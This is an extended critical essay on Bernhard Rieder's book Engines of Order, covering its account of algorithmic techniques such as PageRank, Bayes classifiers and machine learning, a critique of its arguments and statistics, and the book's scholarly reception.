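# Bernhard Rieder's Engines of Order (2020): its argument and reception

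## The book and its account of how software is made

Bernhard Rieder's *Engines of Order* (2020) is a study of the methods computers use to search, filter, rank, classify and recommend things, which Rieder collectively calls information ordering. Many of these methods come from information retrieval, a technical field concerned since about the 1950s with building systems for finding documents in a collection. Online services now also apply them to people, products, prices and messages, often without anyone typing a query. Rieder examines what the methods consist of, how they developed, and which ideas about knowledge and order developers adopt when they use them.

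Rieder is an associate professor of new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam. He has little formal technical training, but he started programming in high school, worked as a web developer while at university, and taught programming for about a decade, to beginners and to master's students in computer science. During his doctorate in Paris he built procspace, a program that generated paths from one document to related ones, and this led him to the literature of information retrieval. He calls the encounter a shock, because he could write code comfortably but had known almost nothing about the large stock of methods, now the subject of his book, that others had already worked out and written down.

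Amsterdam University Press published *Engines of Order* in Recursions, a series on media theory, and funding from the Dutch Research Council made the electronic edition free. Routledge now lists an edition too. The chapter on Google's PageRank grew out of a 2012 article, the chapter on machine learning grew out of one from 2017, and the first chapter reuses passages from two other articles.

The first part of the book has three theoretical chapters, on information and order, the philosophy of technology, and how people make software. The second has four historical chapters on groups of techniques: indexing documents by freely combined keywords, which leads on to the modern database; treating text statistically; machine learning; and network analysis. The conclusion returns to the economic and political setting.

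Rieder's thesis concerns techniques for ordering information, not all software. Developers who build search engines or recommender systems draw on a public stock of techniques that has accumulated over decades. Those techniques have their own content, which cannot be deduced from the general principles of computation or from the aims of the company that uses them. Because so much of life now passes through such systems, that content affects what "relevance", "authority" or "order" mean in practice. The first part of the book prepares for this thesis by making broader claims about how software comes into being, with examples from operating systems and programming languages.

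### Code, algorithms and techniques

Rieder begins by criticizing software studies, the branch of media studies that examines software as a cultural matter. He complains that its scholars keep returning to code, a strange hybrid that a person writes as text and a machine executes, in the hope that explaining code will explain software. Using an analogy he calls clumsy, he says they study software as "language" and neglect the "literature", the mass of programs and components that people have written for particular purposes and that can't be inferred from how code works.

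Rieder's best example is David Berry's *The Philosophy of Software* (2011), which includes a complete implementation of Quicksort, a well-known method for sorting a list, to discuss the beauty of code. According to Rieder, Berry does not explain what the code does. A reader who does not know how Quicksort works therefore cannot see why programmers admire it.

Rieder is also skeptical of critical code studies, whose proponents want to interpret source code as a critic interprets a poem. He thinks few humanities scholars will learn to read more than trivial programs in context, and that even fluent reading would not be enough for information ordering, because many of the programs make no sense without probability theory. The point is fair, but it also counts against his own project, which asks readers to follow the mathematics. He addresses the difficulty by going back to when engineers first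 proposed these techniques. They had to explain and defend them in words then, and later textbooks leave out most of that reasoning.

Rieder's complaint is about proportion, and he names exceptions, including Lev Manovich's work on media software and Adrian Mackenzie's *Machine Learners* (2017). He also does not think sociology would fill the gap. An ethnographer who sat with Google's search team would learn a good deal about the team but might still struggle to explain how the ranking mechanisms relate to the earlier methods behind them.

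Rieder wants scholars to study algorithmic techniques, which are reusable, documented ways of making a computer do something that developers adapt and combine. To distinguish a technique from an algorithm, he uses an example from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard multi-volume reference. Knuth opens with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The method divides the first number by the second and keeps the remainder. If the remainder is zero, the second number is the answer; otherwise, the method repeats the division with the second number and the remainder. This method is an algorithm, a finite series of exact steps. Rieder sets beside it a few lines of JavaScript that carry out the same steps. These lines are code, one of many possible ways to write the algorithm so that a machine can run it.

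By a technique, Rieder means a general approach, one level above the algorithm. Knuth begins his pages on sorting by distinguishing such approaches. A program can insert items one at a time in their proper places, as bridge players do with a hand of cards, or it can swap pairs that are in the wrong order. Each approach yields several algorithms, and Quicksort is one of four that work by swapping.

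Spam filtering illustrates all the levels. The idea is that a message's wording reveals whether it is spam. The programmer Paul Graham turned this idea into a technique in 2002, when he proposed treating every word as a statistical clue and having a classifier weigh the clues. An algorithm specifies the exact calculation, and code expresses it in a programming language. The finished system is the filter that a mail provider runs, with its own training messages, its own cutoff for calling something spam, and any other additions. Because of these differences, two providers can use the same technique and still classify the same email differently.

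Rieder also distinguishes "liquid" techniques, which exist as knowledge in textbooks, lectures and people's heads, from "solid" ones, which somebody has packaged as ready-made code. A programmer who calls the sorting function of PHP, a language for building websites, uses Quicksort without having to know the algorithm. With TensorFlow, a free library for machine learning, a newcomer can train a first classifier in little more than an hour. A technique can therefore spread widely among people who understand it only roughly, which is one reason Rieder thinks the ideas inside it deserve attention.

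### What Rieder takes from Simondon

Rieder takes the vocabulary for this account from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who published *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* in 1958. Simondon believed that his culture treated machines either as mere useful matter or as hostile beings, and that both attitudes came from ignorance of how machines work. To remedy this, he proposed mechanology, a discipline alongside psychology and sociology that would study how machines function and evolve. Rieder's subtitle, *A Mechanology of Algorithmic Techniques*, refers to his attempt to do this for one area of software.

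Simondon distinguishes technical objects by how far they can work on their own. An element, such as a screw or a spring, has a capacity but no task, so nobody can call a screw too weak before knowing what it has to hold. An individual, such as a car, is a working whole whose parts depend on one another. An ensemble, such as a factory or a laboratory, is a looser grouping of separate machines that cooperate without merging. Rieder classes algorithmic techniques as elements. He admits that the scheme fits computing imperfectly, because programmers build many single programs like factories, from units that only pass information to one another. He keeps it as an aid to analysis, and it is useful as one, mainly because it stops the reader from treating "the algorithm" of a large service as one thing.

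Simondon describes two main kinds of technical change. One is invention, which introduces a new operating principle. When John Ambrose Fleming heated one of the two electrodes in a vacuum tube, current could flow through the tube in only one direction. Engineers could already get that effect by other means, but Fleming's method was new, and a whole line of electronics developed from it. Simondon therefore classifies machines more by how they work than by what people use them for. This suits information ordering well, since developers have applied the same technique to library documents, then to spam, and later to credit applications.

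Concretization is the slow refinement that follows, in which the parts of a thing that already works become more integrated. The term does not refer to turning an idea into a physical thing. In early combustion engines, each part had one job. Over many versions, engineers made the parts support one another, so that the cylinder block, for instance, also helped to regulate heat.

Rieder has to amend Simondon's account, which was about factory goods. Manufacturers can mass-produce those only once the design has settled, but software costs a lot to design and almost nothing to copy, so a loosely assembled program can reach as many users as a tightly integrated one. Refinement is therefore concentrated in shared parts, such as libraries, compilers and operating systems, while the programs that people build on top stay improvised and easy to change. This refinement can matter as much as invention.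 Rieder cites a 2009 demonstration by Raina, Madhavan and Ng that powerful learning methods could run on the graphics processors of ordinary computers, and argues that nobody could have used the methods at large scale otherwise.

Rieder's last borrowing from Simondon is the distinction between the objective and objectal sides of a technical object. The objective side is how the object works and what that enables it to do. The objectal side is what happens to it in markets, habits and social life after it leaves its maker. A car, for example, has a great deal of social meaning, but only because it moves when somebody presses the pedal. Simondon used "objectal" in a single lecture, and the sharp contrast owes much to a later interpreter, Jean-Yves Chateau. Rieder uses the distinction to try to avoid two familiar positions, that technology develops by an inner necessity and that it is passive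 material shaped by outside social forces.

One critic he cites, Simon Mills, has called Simondon's emphasis on the objective side unbalanced. Rieder replies that the emphasis corrects a culture that leans the other way. That is a reasonable defense of Simondon, but the distinction between the objective side and use is harder to maintain for ordering techniques than for engines. A diode conducts in one direction whatever anyone wants from it, but a ranking method needs some measure of what should come first, which already implies a use. Rieder partly concedes this when he writes that software responds to social and economic demands more readily than assembly-line goods do. The distinction is most useful for separating what a method can do from what somebody has set it to do.

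### One technique in two settings

Rieder uses the term "orchestration" for arranging techniques, data, interfaces and goals into a particular working system. He illustrates it with PageRank, the method Google made famous for scoring a web page by the links that lead to it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know who carries authority in a Twitter discussion. She collects posts by keyword through Twitter's interface for outside programs, which shapes the data and limits how much she can take. DMI-TCAT, a collection tool that Rieder helped write, turns the posts into a network that links users to the people they mention. She opens the network in Gephi, a free network analysis program, and runs PageRank with its one adjustable setting at the default of 0.85, which gives every user a score. She colors each user's point on a diagram by score, and another technique sets the points' positions on the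 flat screen.

Google Search also uses PageRank, but almost everything around it differs. Google applies the method to web pages, alongside other techniques that match pages to the query and adjust the results to users' behavior, and the whole system depends on web crawlers and data centers. A person using Gephi can study a network through the scores, change the setting and look again, whereas people using Google Search cannot change the setting, even though the scores help determine which pages they see.

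Even this modest case involves several choices. The keyword determines who is in the network, and treating a mention as a sign of authority is a decision about meaning that no formula can settle, since people also mention those they despise. Rieder uses the example to argue against describing machine learning and similar fields as "applied" statistics or logic, because the word "applied" hides these decisions. But the example also creates a difficulty for him, because if so much depends on the arrangement, a reader may wonder how much studying the technique alone can reveal.

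### Studying closed systems through open techniques

The difficulty bears on the most ambitious claim in the first part of the book, which is an answer to secrecy. Critics of Google or Facebook often run into the fact that outsiders cannot inspect the systems. Rieder suggests a way around. Set out in steps, which he does not do himself, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Companies keep their working systems closed.
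2. Developers build those systems from techniques on the public record.
3. Techniques set the limits of what a system can do.
4. Anyone who studies the techniques therefore gains knowledge of the systems without needing access to them.

The first premise is broadly true. Google does not publish the current makeup of its ranking, although its founders described PageRank in two research papers and Larry Page described it again in two patents. Rieder adds that "black box" is too neat an image for such services. He prefers "black foam", because it is hard to say where one system stops and the next begins. If he is right, secrecy is only part of the problem, because even an inspector with full access would have to work out what to inspect.

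Rieder has plenty of evidence for the second premise. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, held 14 million questions and 23 million answers in late 2017. Old techniques also stay in use. Quicksort dates from about 1959, and the relational model, a way of organizing databases that Edgar Codd published in 1970, still underlies most record handling. But Rieder grants that most programmers and companies package some techniques for their own use and never share them, and that many large web companies build their own database software.

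Rieder partly answers this with the idea, adapted from Michel Foucault, that truly new techniques are rare. On this view, most new software recombines old elements, so whatever a company hides is probably a variation on something known. This seems plausible for databases and sorting. It is weaker as a general rule, because the evidence that new techniques are rare comes from the public record, which would not include techniques that companies managed to keep secret.

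The worry is greater for today's leading AI developers than it was for the search engines and social networks that Rieder had in view. The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose, was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release. A low score does not prove that a company relies on secret techniques, since it could use only textbook methods and still score badly by hiding its data. The weak form of the second premise, that the foundations of these systems are public, therefore survives. The stronger form, that the public record covers most of what makes them behave as they do, looks doubtful, and without something close to it the argument can yield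 little knowledge of a particular model.

The third premise depends heavily on what "limits" means. Rieder asks whether the first computer could have run GroupLens, a recommender system from 1994. Leaving speed and storage aside, it could have, but nobody had yet worked out how to express "making a good recommendation" as a procedure. In this sense, techniques limit what developers can build at a given time, though they still leave a wide range of possibilities. Rieder says explicitly that nobody can deduce a program's effects in the world from the techniques in it. His own test of PageRank on a small random network supports this. When he lowers the method's one setting from 0.85 to 0.4, the page in seventh place moves to first.

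Inferring a program's technique from its behavior is no more reliable. For years Rieder maintained Netvizz, a tool that collected data from Facebook, and one part of it followed links between pages. He wrote that part as a procedure that calls itself again for every new page it finds. He notes that he could have used a simple waiting list instead and produced the same general behavior.

So the conclusion is only partly right. Studying techniques can show what sort of evidence a method can use, what it has to ignore, and where a designer must make a choice. This helps critics and regulators know what to ask, but it cannot explain why a bank's system turned down a particular applicant. Rieder does not claim that it can, although his opening contrast between hidden systems and open techniques may lead a hopeful reader to expect more.

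By the end of the seventh chapter, Rieder has conceded much of this. He quotes Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, who said in 2018 that competitive advantage comes from "the hard work of what you do with the algorithm" and from the processes around a product, rather than from the core algorithm. Rieder agrees, and concludes that techniques provide the vocabulary of such systems while the way companies "speak" it is becoming harder to decipher. He imagines a search company that tries several values of the PageRank setting on random groups of users and keeps whichever value leads most people to click the first result. The technique and the existence of the setting are public, but the value comes from an experiment that only the company can see, and it may change with the next experiment.

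Anyone can learn from the original PageRank papers that a link counts for more when it comes from a page that itself scores highly, and can infer that the method tends to favor sites that established sites already link to. But the papers date from the late 1990s, so a reader cannot learn from them how much weight Google gives that tendency now.

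## How ordering techniques act on what they order

Rieder takes the word "engine" from Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a book about the mathematical models used in financial markets. MacKenzie argued that these models help shape the markets they describe, whereas a camera leaves its scene unchanged. The models have this effect because investors trade on them and regulators design markets around them, and the effect is stronger once software applies a model automatically. Rieder thinks ordering techniques can work through both people's ideas and software, but he is more interested in the software.

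An engine of order, in Rieder's sense, is an ordering technique built into an infrastructure so that its results change the domain it describes. PageRank meets this definition inside Google Search, where it affects which sites people visit and therefore which sites attract new links, but not on a researcher's laptop.

### The feedback loop

Individualized pricing in online shops shows how such an engine runs:

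1. The shop records what a visitor does, along with her location, her software and her browsing history.
2. A technique compares this record with the records of millions of other shoppers and estimates the best price to charge her.
3. A fraction of a second later, the page shows her that price.
4. She buys or leaves, and her response joins the data behind the next estimate.

Suppose a shop offers a customer a kettle for 45 euros instead of 40, and she buys it. The shop has evidence that people like her will pay 45 only because it tried that price, and it has learned nothing about what she would have done at 40. Its data record how people behave in an environment it has already arranged. Human judgment now rests with the people who design and monitor the system.

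To support the pricing example, Rieder quotes a 2015 White House report's forecast that sellers would move from charging by broad demographic group toward personalized prices. Because this was a forecast, the example explains the loop but is weaker evidence of how many shops use one. A simpler loop dates from around 1960, when M. E. Maron, an early researcher in information retrieval, proposed ranking documents partly by how often readers had used them. Documents near the top of such a list get more use, which keeps them there.

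### Why the techniques spread

Machine learning and network analysis date from the 1960s at the latest, but companies adopted them widely only in the two decades before the book appeared. Rieder gives three conditions to explain the delay.

Rieder uses "computerization" to mean that people now carry out much of their lives through software, as well as that machines have become faster. He grants that many applications had to wait for the faster machines. The software divides an activity into separate actions that a computer can record, as Facebook does with friendship. The screen that captures these actions can also display the results of analyzing them, so findings can take effect there without anyone having to deliver them.

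The founders of information retrieval set out to solve the problem of information overload. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush complained that scientists were struggling to keep up with the growing volume of research. Rieder extends the point from documents to markets. Online platforms make it easy to find a partner and agree on a deal, so they can offer more goods, apartments, drivers or possible dates than anyone could look through, and they need a way to narrow the choice. Email has a similar problem because sending a message costs almost nothing. Spam filters keep the system usable without closing it to strangers.

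The third condition, social diversification, is that people in wealthy liberal societies live more varied lives than earlier generations did, and broad categories such as class now reveal less about any one person. But education, income and cultural taste still tend to go together, as the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu found. Ordering techniques need both the variety, to have something to sort, and these correlations, to have patterns to find.

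Rieder admits that his sketch of social change is superficial. The conditions are also less separate than they appear in the list. In his conclusion, he asks whether overload and the spread of markets created a demand for ordering techniques or were consequences of computerization. He prefers not to name a first cause. But if computerization was even partly responsible, platforms helped to create the problem that they now sell a way to manage.

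### Interested readings of reality

Rieder uses the phrase "interested reading of reality" to describe drawing patterns from data to serve a chosen goal. He develops the idea from the Bayes classifier, a statistical method common in spam filters, and extends it to machine learning in general.

One of Rieder's examples is a payday lender that judges applicants by their Facebook data. The lender learns from past borrowers, who have in effect labeled their own profiles by repaying or defaulting, so it doesn't need a sociologist to explain which tastes go with which incomes. A program calculates how strongly each item in a profile is associated with repayment, and even a trivial preference becomes a small piece of evidence about credit. An employer or a dating site would interpret the same profiles differently because, as Rieder puts it, "we know based on the decision we want to make". These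 interpretations can all be true, but each exists because somebody had a particular decision to make.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has compared machine learning to farming, because farmers leave most of the work to nature. Rieder finds the comparison apt for another reason, since farmers want crops rather than a theory of biology.

The most important choice is therefore the goal. Many online services measure success by clicks or time spent, and Rieder traces the justification to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy. On this reasoning, whatever users do is what they want, so a music service can count every recommended song that someone plays as both a satisfied wish and extra business. The reasoning is circular, and a service that relies on it cannot detect when a listener regrets a click. Other goals are possible. In 2018 Mark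 Zuckerberg described asking panels of Facebook users to rank posts by how meaningful they found them. Rieder imagines the company training a classifier on those rankings and applying it to everybody, in which case the same technique would produce a different feed.

Rieder sums up the position by calling algorithmic techniques "seemingly impartial ways to pursue deeply partial objectives". A classifier is impartial in that it applies the same calculation to every applicant, but somebody has chosen the data, the attributes and the definition of success.

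Rieder distinguishes this argument from the more familiar complaints that algorithms are biased or opaque. He calls those discussions necessary but thinks the techniques may challenge social institutions more deeply than either complaint suggests. Even if a lender had an accurate model, no prejudice in its data, and a method that anyone could read, it could still set the price of credit by people's tastes and friendships. People with little money would probably pay more, since having little money helps to predict default.

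How far this goes beyond the charge of bias depends on what bias means. Many critics call unequal results biased whatever their cause, and they would object to this lender too. Rieder's argument is more distinctive when he questions the goal itself. Some courts use software to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, and critics ask whether the estimates are fair to different groups. Rieder asks whether the same methods could instead identify the support most likely to help an offender return to society. He concedes that the idea may seem far-fetched, but people auditing the software for bias would not normally consider it.

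### Better than a coin toss

A prediction made for profit only has to be good enough to make money, and Rieder argues that this standard is often very low. A business may need only to beat a coin toss, and he thinks a level of 0.51 would satisfy many. He cites figures of 0.93 for predicting gender and 0.88 for predicting sexual orientation to show that available methods do far better.

The figures come from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), a study of the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. The researchers recorded which of 55,814 things each person had liked, compressed these records into at most 100 numbers per person, and used the numbers to predict personal traits. They tested each model on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

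Rieder calls the results accuracy, which is understandable because Kosinski and colleagues use the word themselves and write that they "correctly classified" men and women in 93 percent of cases. But the figures they report are values of the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Accuracy is the share of all people whom a model puts in the right class. An AUC of 0.88 means that when one gay man and one straight man are chosen at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Rieder also does not mention that the 0.88 applies only to men and that the figure for women was 0.75.

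Accuracy and AUC can differ widely when one group is much smaller than the other. Kosinski and colleagues labeled 4.3 percent of the men homosexual, based on whom users said they were interested in. A program that called every man straight would be about 96 percent accurate, but its AUC would be only 0.50, no better than chance, because it gives everyone the same score. An AUC of 0.88 is a real achievement, even though an accuracy of 88 percent would be worse than that program's.

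It is still a weak basis for judging individuals. If the scores of gay and straight men follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cutoff that flags about 80 percent of the gay men and 20 percent of the straight men. In a group of 1,000 men, 43 of them gay, the program would flag about 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so only 15 percent of its flags would be right. That might please an advertiser, since it is more than three times the share of gay men in the whole group. But it could be dangerous for the men, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life.

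So Rieder is right that Likes reveal a great deal, but his two figures are not on the same scale as 51 percent accuracy. Whether 51 percent is enough depends on the value of a correct decision and the loss from an error. If a company makes a million decisions at that accuracy, gaining one unit from each correct one and losing one on each error, it gains 510,000, loses 490,000 and keeps 20,000. That is only 0.02 units per decision, so the method has to be very cheap to run, as Rieder says such methods are.

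If an error costs nine times what a success earns, the same company loses 3.9 million units. It would need nine successes to pay for each error, so it would have to be right 90 percent of the time to break even. Lending can resemble this case, since a default may cost far more than the interest on a good loan. In advertising, a success often earns far more than an error costs. If a sale earns fifty times what a wasted advertisement costs, the advertiser breaks even when about 2 percent of advertisements succeed. Rieder's other standard for advertising, doing better than random placement, is therefore more useful than the coin toss.

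He concedes in a footnote that many areas need higher precision, and calls the coin toss a slight exaggeration. The claim holds for cheap decisions made in large numbers, where each mistake causes only a small loss. But this calculation includes only the company's gains and losses. A lender that turns away somebody who would have repaid loses a little interest, while the applicant may be unable to pay the rent. The lender does not count the applicant's loss unless somebody makes it do so, which supports Rieder's larger point about whose goals the techniques serve.

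### Capitalism and technical culture

Rieder's conclusion is about who gets to set those goals. He notes that at the end of 2018 the five most valuable companies in the world were Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Tencent. He suggests that such companies can expand into new industries partly because ordering techniques transfer easily from one kind of item to another. He draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from records of human experience, but agrees with the critic Evgeny Morozov that modifying people's behavior is only one way capitalism can profit from computing. He also does not think that computing has to serve these ends.

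Programmers can change software easily, but most people cannot. Rieder cites James Moor, who in 1978 defined software as the programs a given person can change, so that one person's software may be another person's hardware. By that definition, Google's ranking is software for its engineers and hardware for almost everybody else. A single developer can build impressive things from free components, but a large platform also needs servers, staff and masses of user data. Users have also lost some control. Early spam filters learned from the messages each person marked, and some mail programs let users inspect the resulting model. Email providers now do much of this work on their own servers.

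Rieder has tried to criticize such systems by building an alternative. In 2005 he called on Google to give outside developers access to its search index. To make the proposal concrete, he built TermCloud Search with a service that let outsiders work with Yahoo's search results. The program fetched 500 results for a query, each already tagged with keywords, and displayed the keywords as a word cloud. A user who searched for "bp" could click on "oil spill" to see the results with that tag, and the program highlighted the terms that most often appeared alongside it. Users could also select several terms at once. Google generally tries to answer a question as quickly as possible, whereas Rieder wanted to treat the query as a topic with several sides that a person might explore before settling on an answer.

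Rieder is modest about this small experiment, but it makes his criticism easy to grasp, because anyone who used it could see that a ranked list is only one way to present search results. It also illustrates his point about resources, since the program depended on a Yahoo service that no longer exists.

Rieder's remedy is technical culture, Simondon's ideal of a society that understands technology as part of human culture. He wants people to know enough about techniques to recognize where designers had a choice and to imagine other arrangements, though he doesn't mean that everyone should learn to program. He finds many critics of technology too defensive, because they ask for privacy, transparency and accountability and would be content with a search engine just like Google that respected privacy. He would rather ask how YouTube's recommendations ought to work, and whether computing could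 have a public mission like a public library's. He thinks humanities scholars could help design such systems, and he accepts that people will sometimes have to refuse a technology outright.

One objection is that understanding does not by itself change who has power. An applicant who knows exactly how a credit model works still cannot change it, and the people who understand these systems best often work for the companies that own them.

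Rieder concedes in his introduction that technical culture is "certainly not enough" to solve concrete problems, and he writes in his conclusion that societies also need political imagination. But he argues that political demands depend on technical understanding. People who cannot picture how a system might work differently can ask its owners to correct mistakes, but they will find it hard to say what they want instead. For large platforms, he points to proposals for "cooperative responsibility", under which companies would share design decisions with other institutions and the public.

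This is a good reason to think technical culture would help, but Rieder leaves open which institutions should take part and what would make a company accept their decisions. He also overstates the need for technical culture in some cases. A legislature wouldn't need to know how a classifier works to forbid lenders from using Facebook data, though it would need much more technical knowledge to decide how lenders should judge applicants instead.

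## Reviews of the book and its place in the study of algorithms

Ryan Shaw, an information scientist, reviewed *Engines of Order* in 2021 in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*. The journal, which began in 1950 as *American Documentation*, is itself part of the history the book covers. Mortimer Taube, for example, published there on coordinate indexing, in which an indexer describes a document by separate keywords and a searcher combines them freely.

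Rieder expected information scientists to find his approach odd. He warns them in the first chapter that he will pass over distinctions they consider important, such as those between classification and categorization, or between data, information and knowledge, and refers them to standard works by Robert Glushko and Elaine Svenonius. He passes over the distinctions because he wants to know what engineers did with such words, which they often used loosely. That is fair for a history, but the distinctions can matter. A library classification normally gives a book one place on the shelf, while keywords let it belong to any number of overlapping groups, and Rieder treats the move from one to the other as a change in the idea of order.

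Two scholars close to the subject wrote the publisher's endorsements, which the Dutch bookseller Donner reproduces. One of them, Lev Manovich of the City University of New York, writes that several key data techniques receive proper theoretical and historical attention "for the first time". This overstates the book's novelty on machine learning, since Adrian Mackenzie had published a book on it three years earlier, but it is more accurate for early information retrieval, which media scholars had mostly ignored. Manovich is one of the few writers on software whom Rieder exempts from his criticism of the field.

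Dominique Cardon, a sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris, calls the book an "exciting archaeology" of techniques. The word suggests media archaeology, a branch of media studies that searches old and forgotten media for alternatives to the usual story of progress. Rieder describes his relationship with that approach as "somewhat complicated". He traces the origins of techniques, mostly to the 1960s and 1970s, but he thinks techniques accumulate more than they replace one another, and he is as interested in how developers adapt them now as in where they came from.

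### How old techniques persist

Shortly before the book appeared, Michael Stevenson and Anne Helmond asked Rieder about this persistence in an interview for the journal *Internet Histories*, *The historical trajectories of algorithmic techniques* (2020). He told them that people who make software are "constantly faced with the 'legacies' of previous work". The interview is part of a special issue on "legacy systems", which usually means old computer systems that an organization still depends on. Helmond explains that the issue extended the phrase to ideas and past decisions that survive in later technology. Another contributor, Meg Leta Jones, wrote about the disputes over the cookie, the small file a website uses to recognize a returning browser.

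The legacies Rieder describes are harder to notice than old software. A bank usually knows how old its payroll system is and can plan to replace it, but a developer can write a new program that contains a technique from the 1960s. When M. E. Maron proposed what became the Bayes classifier in 1961, he assumed that statistics on selected words were enough to predict a document's subject reasonably well. Rieder notes that Maron wrote almost nothing else in the paper about the nature of language. A programmer who builds a spam filter on the same method relies on a version of the same assumption, even if all the code is new.

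Today's developers need not share Maron's aims. A technique can keep its assumptions about evidence even when people use it in ways its inventor never considered, so an account of its origins can explain those assumptions better than it can explain the later uses.

Helmond calls the book "a strong theoretical contribution to software studies". She and Stevenson knew the work well, but they were also Rieder's colleagues at Amsterdam, so her praise counts for less than an independent reviewer's would.

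### Search engines and their politics

Critical algorithm studies is research in the humanities and social sciences on the power and social effects of algorithms. Rieder accepts its central premise, that algorithms shape culture and affect individual lives, but he examines something different from most researchers in the field.

In "Shaping the Web" (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early account of why search rankings matter politically. They examined how search engines made some sites prominent and others practically invisible, and argued that the public had an interest in the outcome. As a first step, they wanted search companies to disclose their rules. If a small newspaper's website dropped from the first page of results to the fifth, for example, one would ask whether those rules favor large or popular sites, and who loses as a result.

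Rieder agrees that ranking is political, but he doubts that any ranking could be neutral. He takes up what the legal scholar James Grimmelmann called the search engine's dilemma: it has to rank pages to be useful, yet no technical procedure can judge contested cultural matters in a way everyone will accept as objective. Disclosure would show the newspaper why it fell in the ranking, but would not determine its correct position. Rieder would look at what the method counts as evidence of quality, such as links from other sites, and what other methods would count instead.

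Rieder's approach is better for finding alternatives but worse for finding harm, because a history of the technique doesn't provide the necessary comparison between the sites that gain and those that lose.

### How engineers made "relevance" calculable

Tarleton Gillespie's essay "The Relevance of Algorithms" (2014) concerns what happens once the public depends on such rankings. Gillespie argues that algorithms now help determine "what there is to know and how to know it". He also considers how people change their behavior to suit algorithms, as the newspaper might by rewriting its headlines for the search engine. Rieder is also interested in algorithms as a source of public knowledge, but he looks at an earlier stage, when engineers had to turn words like "relevance" into something a computer could calculate.

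He takes his model from Philip Agre, an artificial intelligence researcher who became a social theorist. Agre showed how researchers in his former field had redefined human action. They treated action as carrying out plans, and a plan as a series of steps, much like a computer program, so a machine that ran the program could count as acting. Agre argued that a word like "planning" is exact when it refers to the program but very vague when it refers to human life, and that researchers move between the two meanings.

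Rieder finds a similar move in Warren Weaver's introduction to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from the late 1940s. Shannon had shown how to measure the transmission of symbols regardless of their meaning. Weaver suggested that the theory would need only minor additions to cover meaning, which made it reasonable to study language through statistics.

Information retrieval broadly followed this program, but with little interest in what meaning or knowledge is. F. W. Lancaster wrote in 1968 that a retrieval system does not inform users about their subject, only about whether relevant documents exist and where to find them. The field needed a way to measure success more than a theory. Since 1992 researchers have entered their systems in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of competitions that scores each system against the judgments of human experts, so a system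 can do well even if nobody can say what made the documents relevant.

Rieder calls the experts' judgments known "right answers", which makes the test sound more independent of the systems than it usually is. In TREC's standard method, the organizers pool the documents that the competing systems rank highest, the experts judge only that pool, and the scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant. The competing systems therefore help determine what can count as a right answer, which strengthens Rieder's argument that "relevance" takes its working meaning from the techniques.

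This history also complicates a familiar criticism of computing, which David Golumbia makes in *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009). Golumbia objects to the belief that formal logic can explain the mind, and his main example is Noam Chomsky's attempt to describe language by a finite set of rules. Rieder accepts that this rationalism has influenced computing but finds little of it in information retrieval. Maron, himself a logician, concluded that translating ordinary language into logic raised more problems than it solved. Chomsky complains that "you learn nothing about the language" from the statistical methods Maron preferred.

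A spam filter relies on examples that people have labeled and a measure of success, with almost no theory of language. A critic who accuses it of reducing language to logic has therefore misunderstood it, and would have to question the examples and the measure instead.

### Opacity and machine learning

Jenna Burrell's "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot understand an algorithm's decisions. Companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the skills to read code, and machine learning can combine so many factors that even an expert with full access struggles to follow the result. Rieder uses Burrell's verb and agrees that computers "think" in ways that may be strange as well as opaque.

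Rieder's book offers the public record of techniques as a partial answer to secrecy, and technical culture as a partial answer to the lack of skills. It offers much less on complexity, because general knowledge of a technique cannot explain an individual decision.

Rieder's choice of example makes the results of machine learning look easier to inspect than they often are. He introduces the field through the Bayes classifier, which he finds "surprisingly instructive" for machine learning as a whole. In its simple form, the classifier gives each word its own weight, so a person can list the words that pushed a message toward the spam folder. No such list exists for a large neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, because the effect of one word depends on the others around it and on many internal values. The Bayes classifier is still a good guide to how machine learning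 depends on examples and chosen goals.

Adrian Mackenzie's *Machine Learners* (2017) is the closest of these works to Rieder's. Both read the technical literature and follow the mathematics, and Mackenzie includes code he ran himself. He treats machine learning as a practice that changes the people who take it up as well as the programs they train, and his title refers to both. Rieder is less concerned with practitioners and covers a wider range of techniques. Only one of his four historical chapters is about machine learning.

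Rieder's wider range lets him examine a kind of order that a study of machine learning alone would miss. A relational database, for example, stores records in tables and returns those that match a query. It learns nothing from its data, but it still affects what an organization can know, since nobody can search for something that the tables have no place for. Mackenzie, however, has a whole book for methods that Rieder must explain in a chapter.

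Rieder also draws on research into "cultural techniques", a German tradition that studies basic operations such as counting, writing and making lists. Liam Young's *List Cultures* (2017) traces the list through many societies and settings, whereas Rieder studies many techniques within software-making. He cites the anthropologist Jack Goody, who argued that written lists let people rearrange what they knew, and so encouraged classification and more complex social organization. Rieder suggests that information ordering may prove equally important. His caution is justified, because Goody could look back over several thousand years, while the techniques in Rieder's book have existed for only a few decades.

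### Rieder's later work

The University of Amsterdam lists several later studies by Rieder of particular systems. In 2021 he and Yarden Skop published an article on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for "toxicity" so that websites can moderate them. They used interviews as well as documentation and public code, although Rieder had argued in the book that an ethnographer who spent time with Google's search team might still be unable to explain the ranking.

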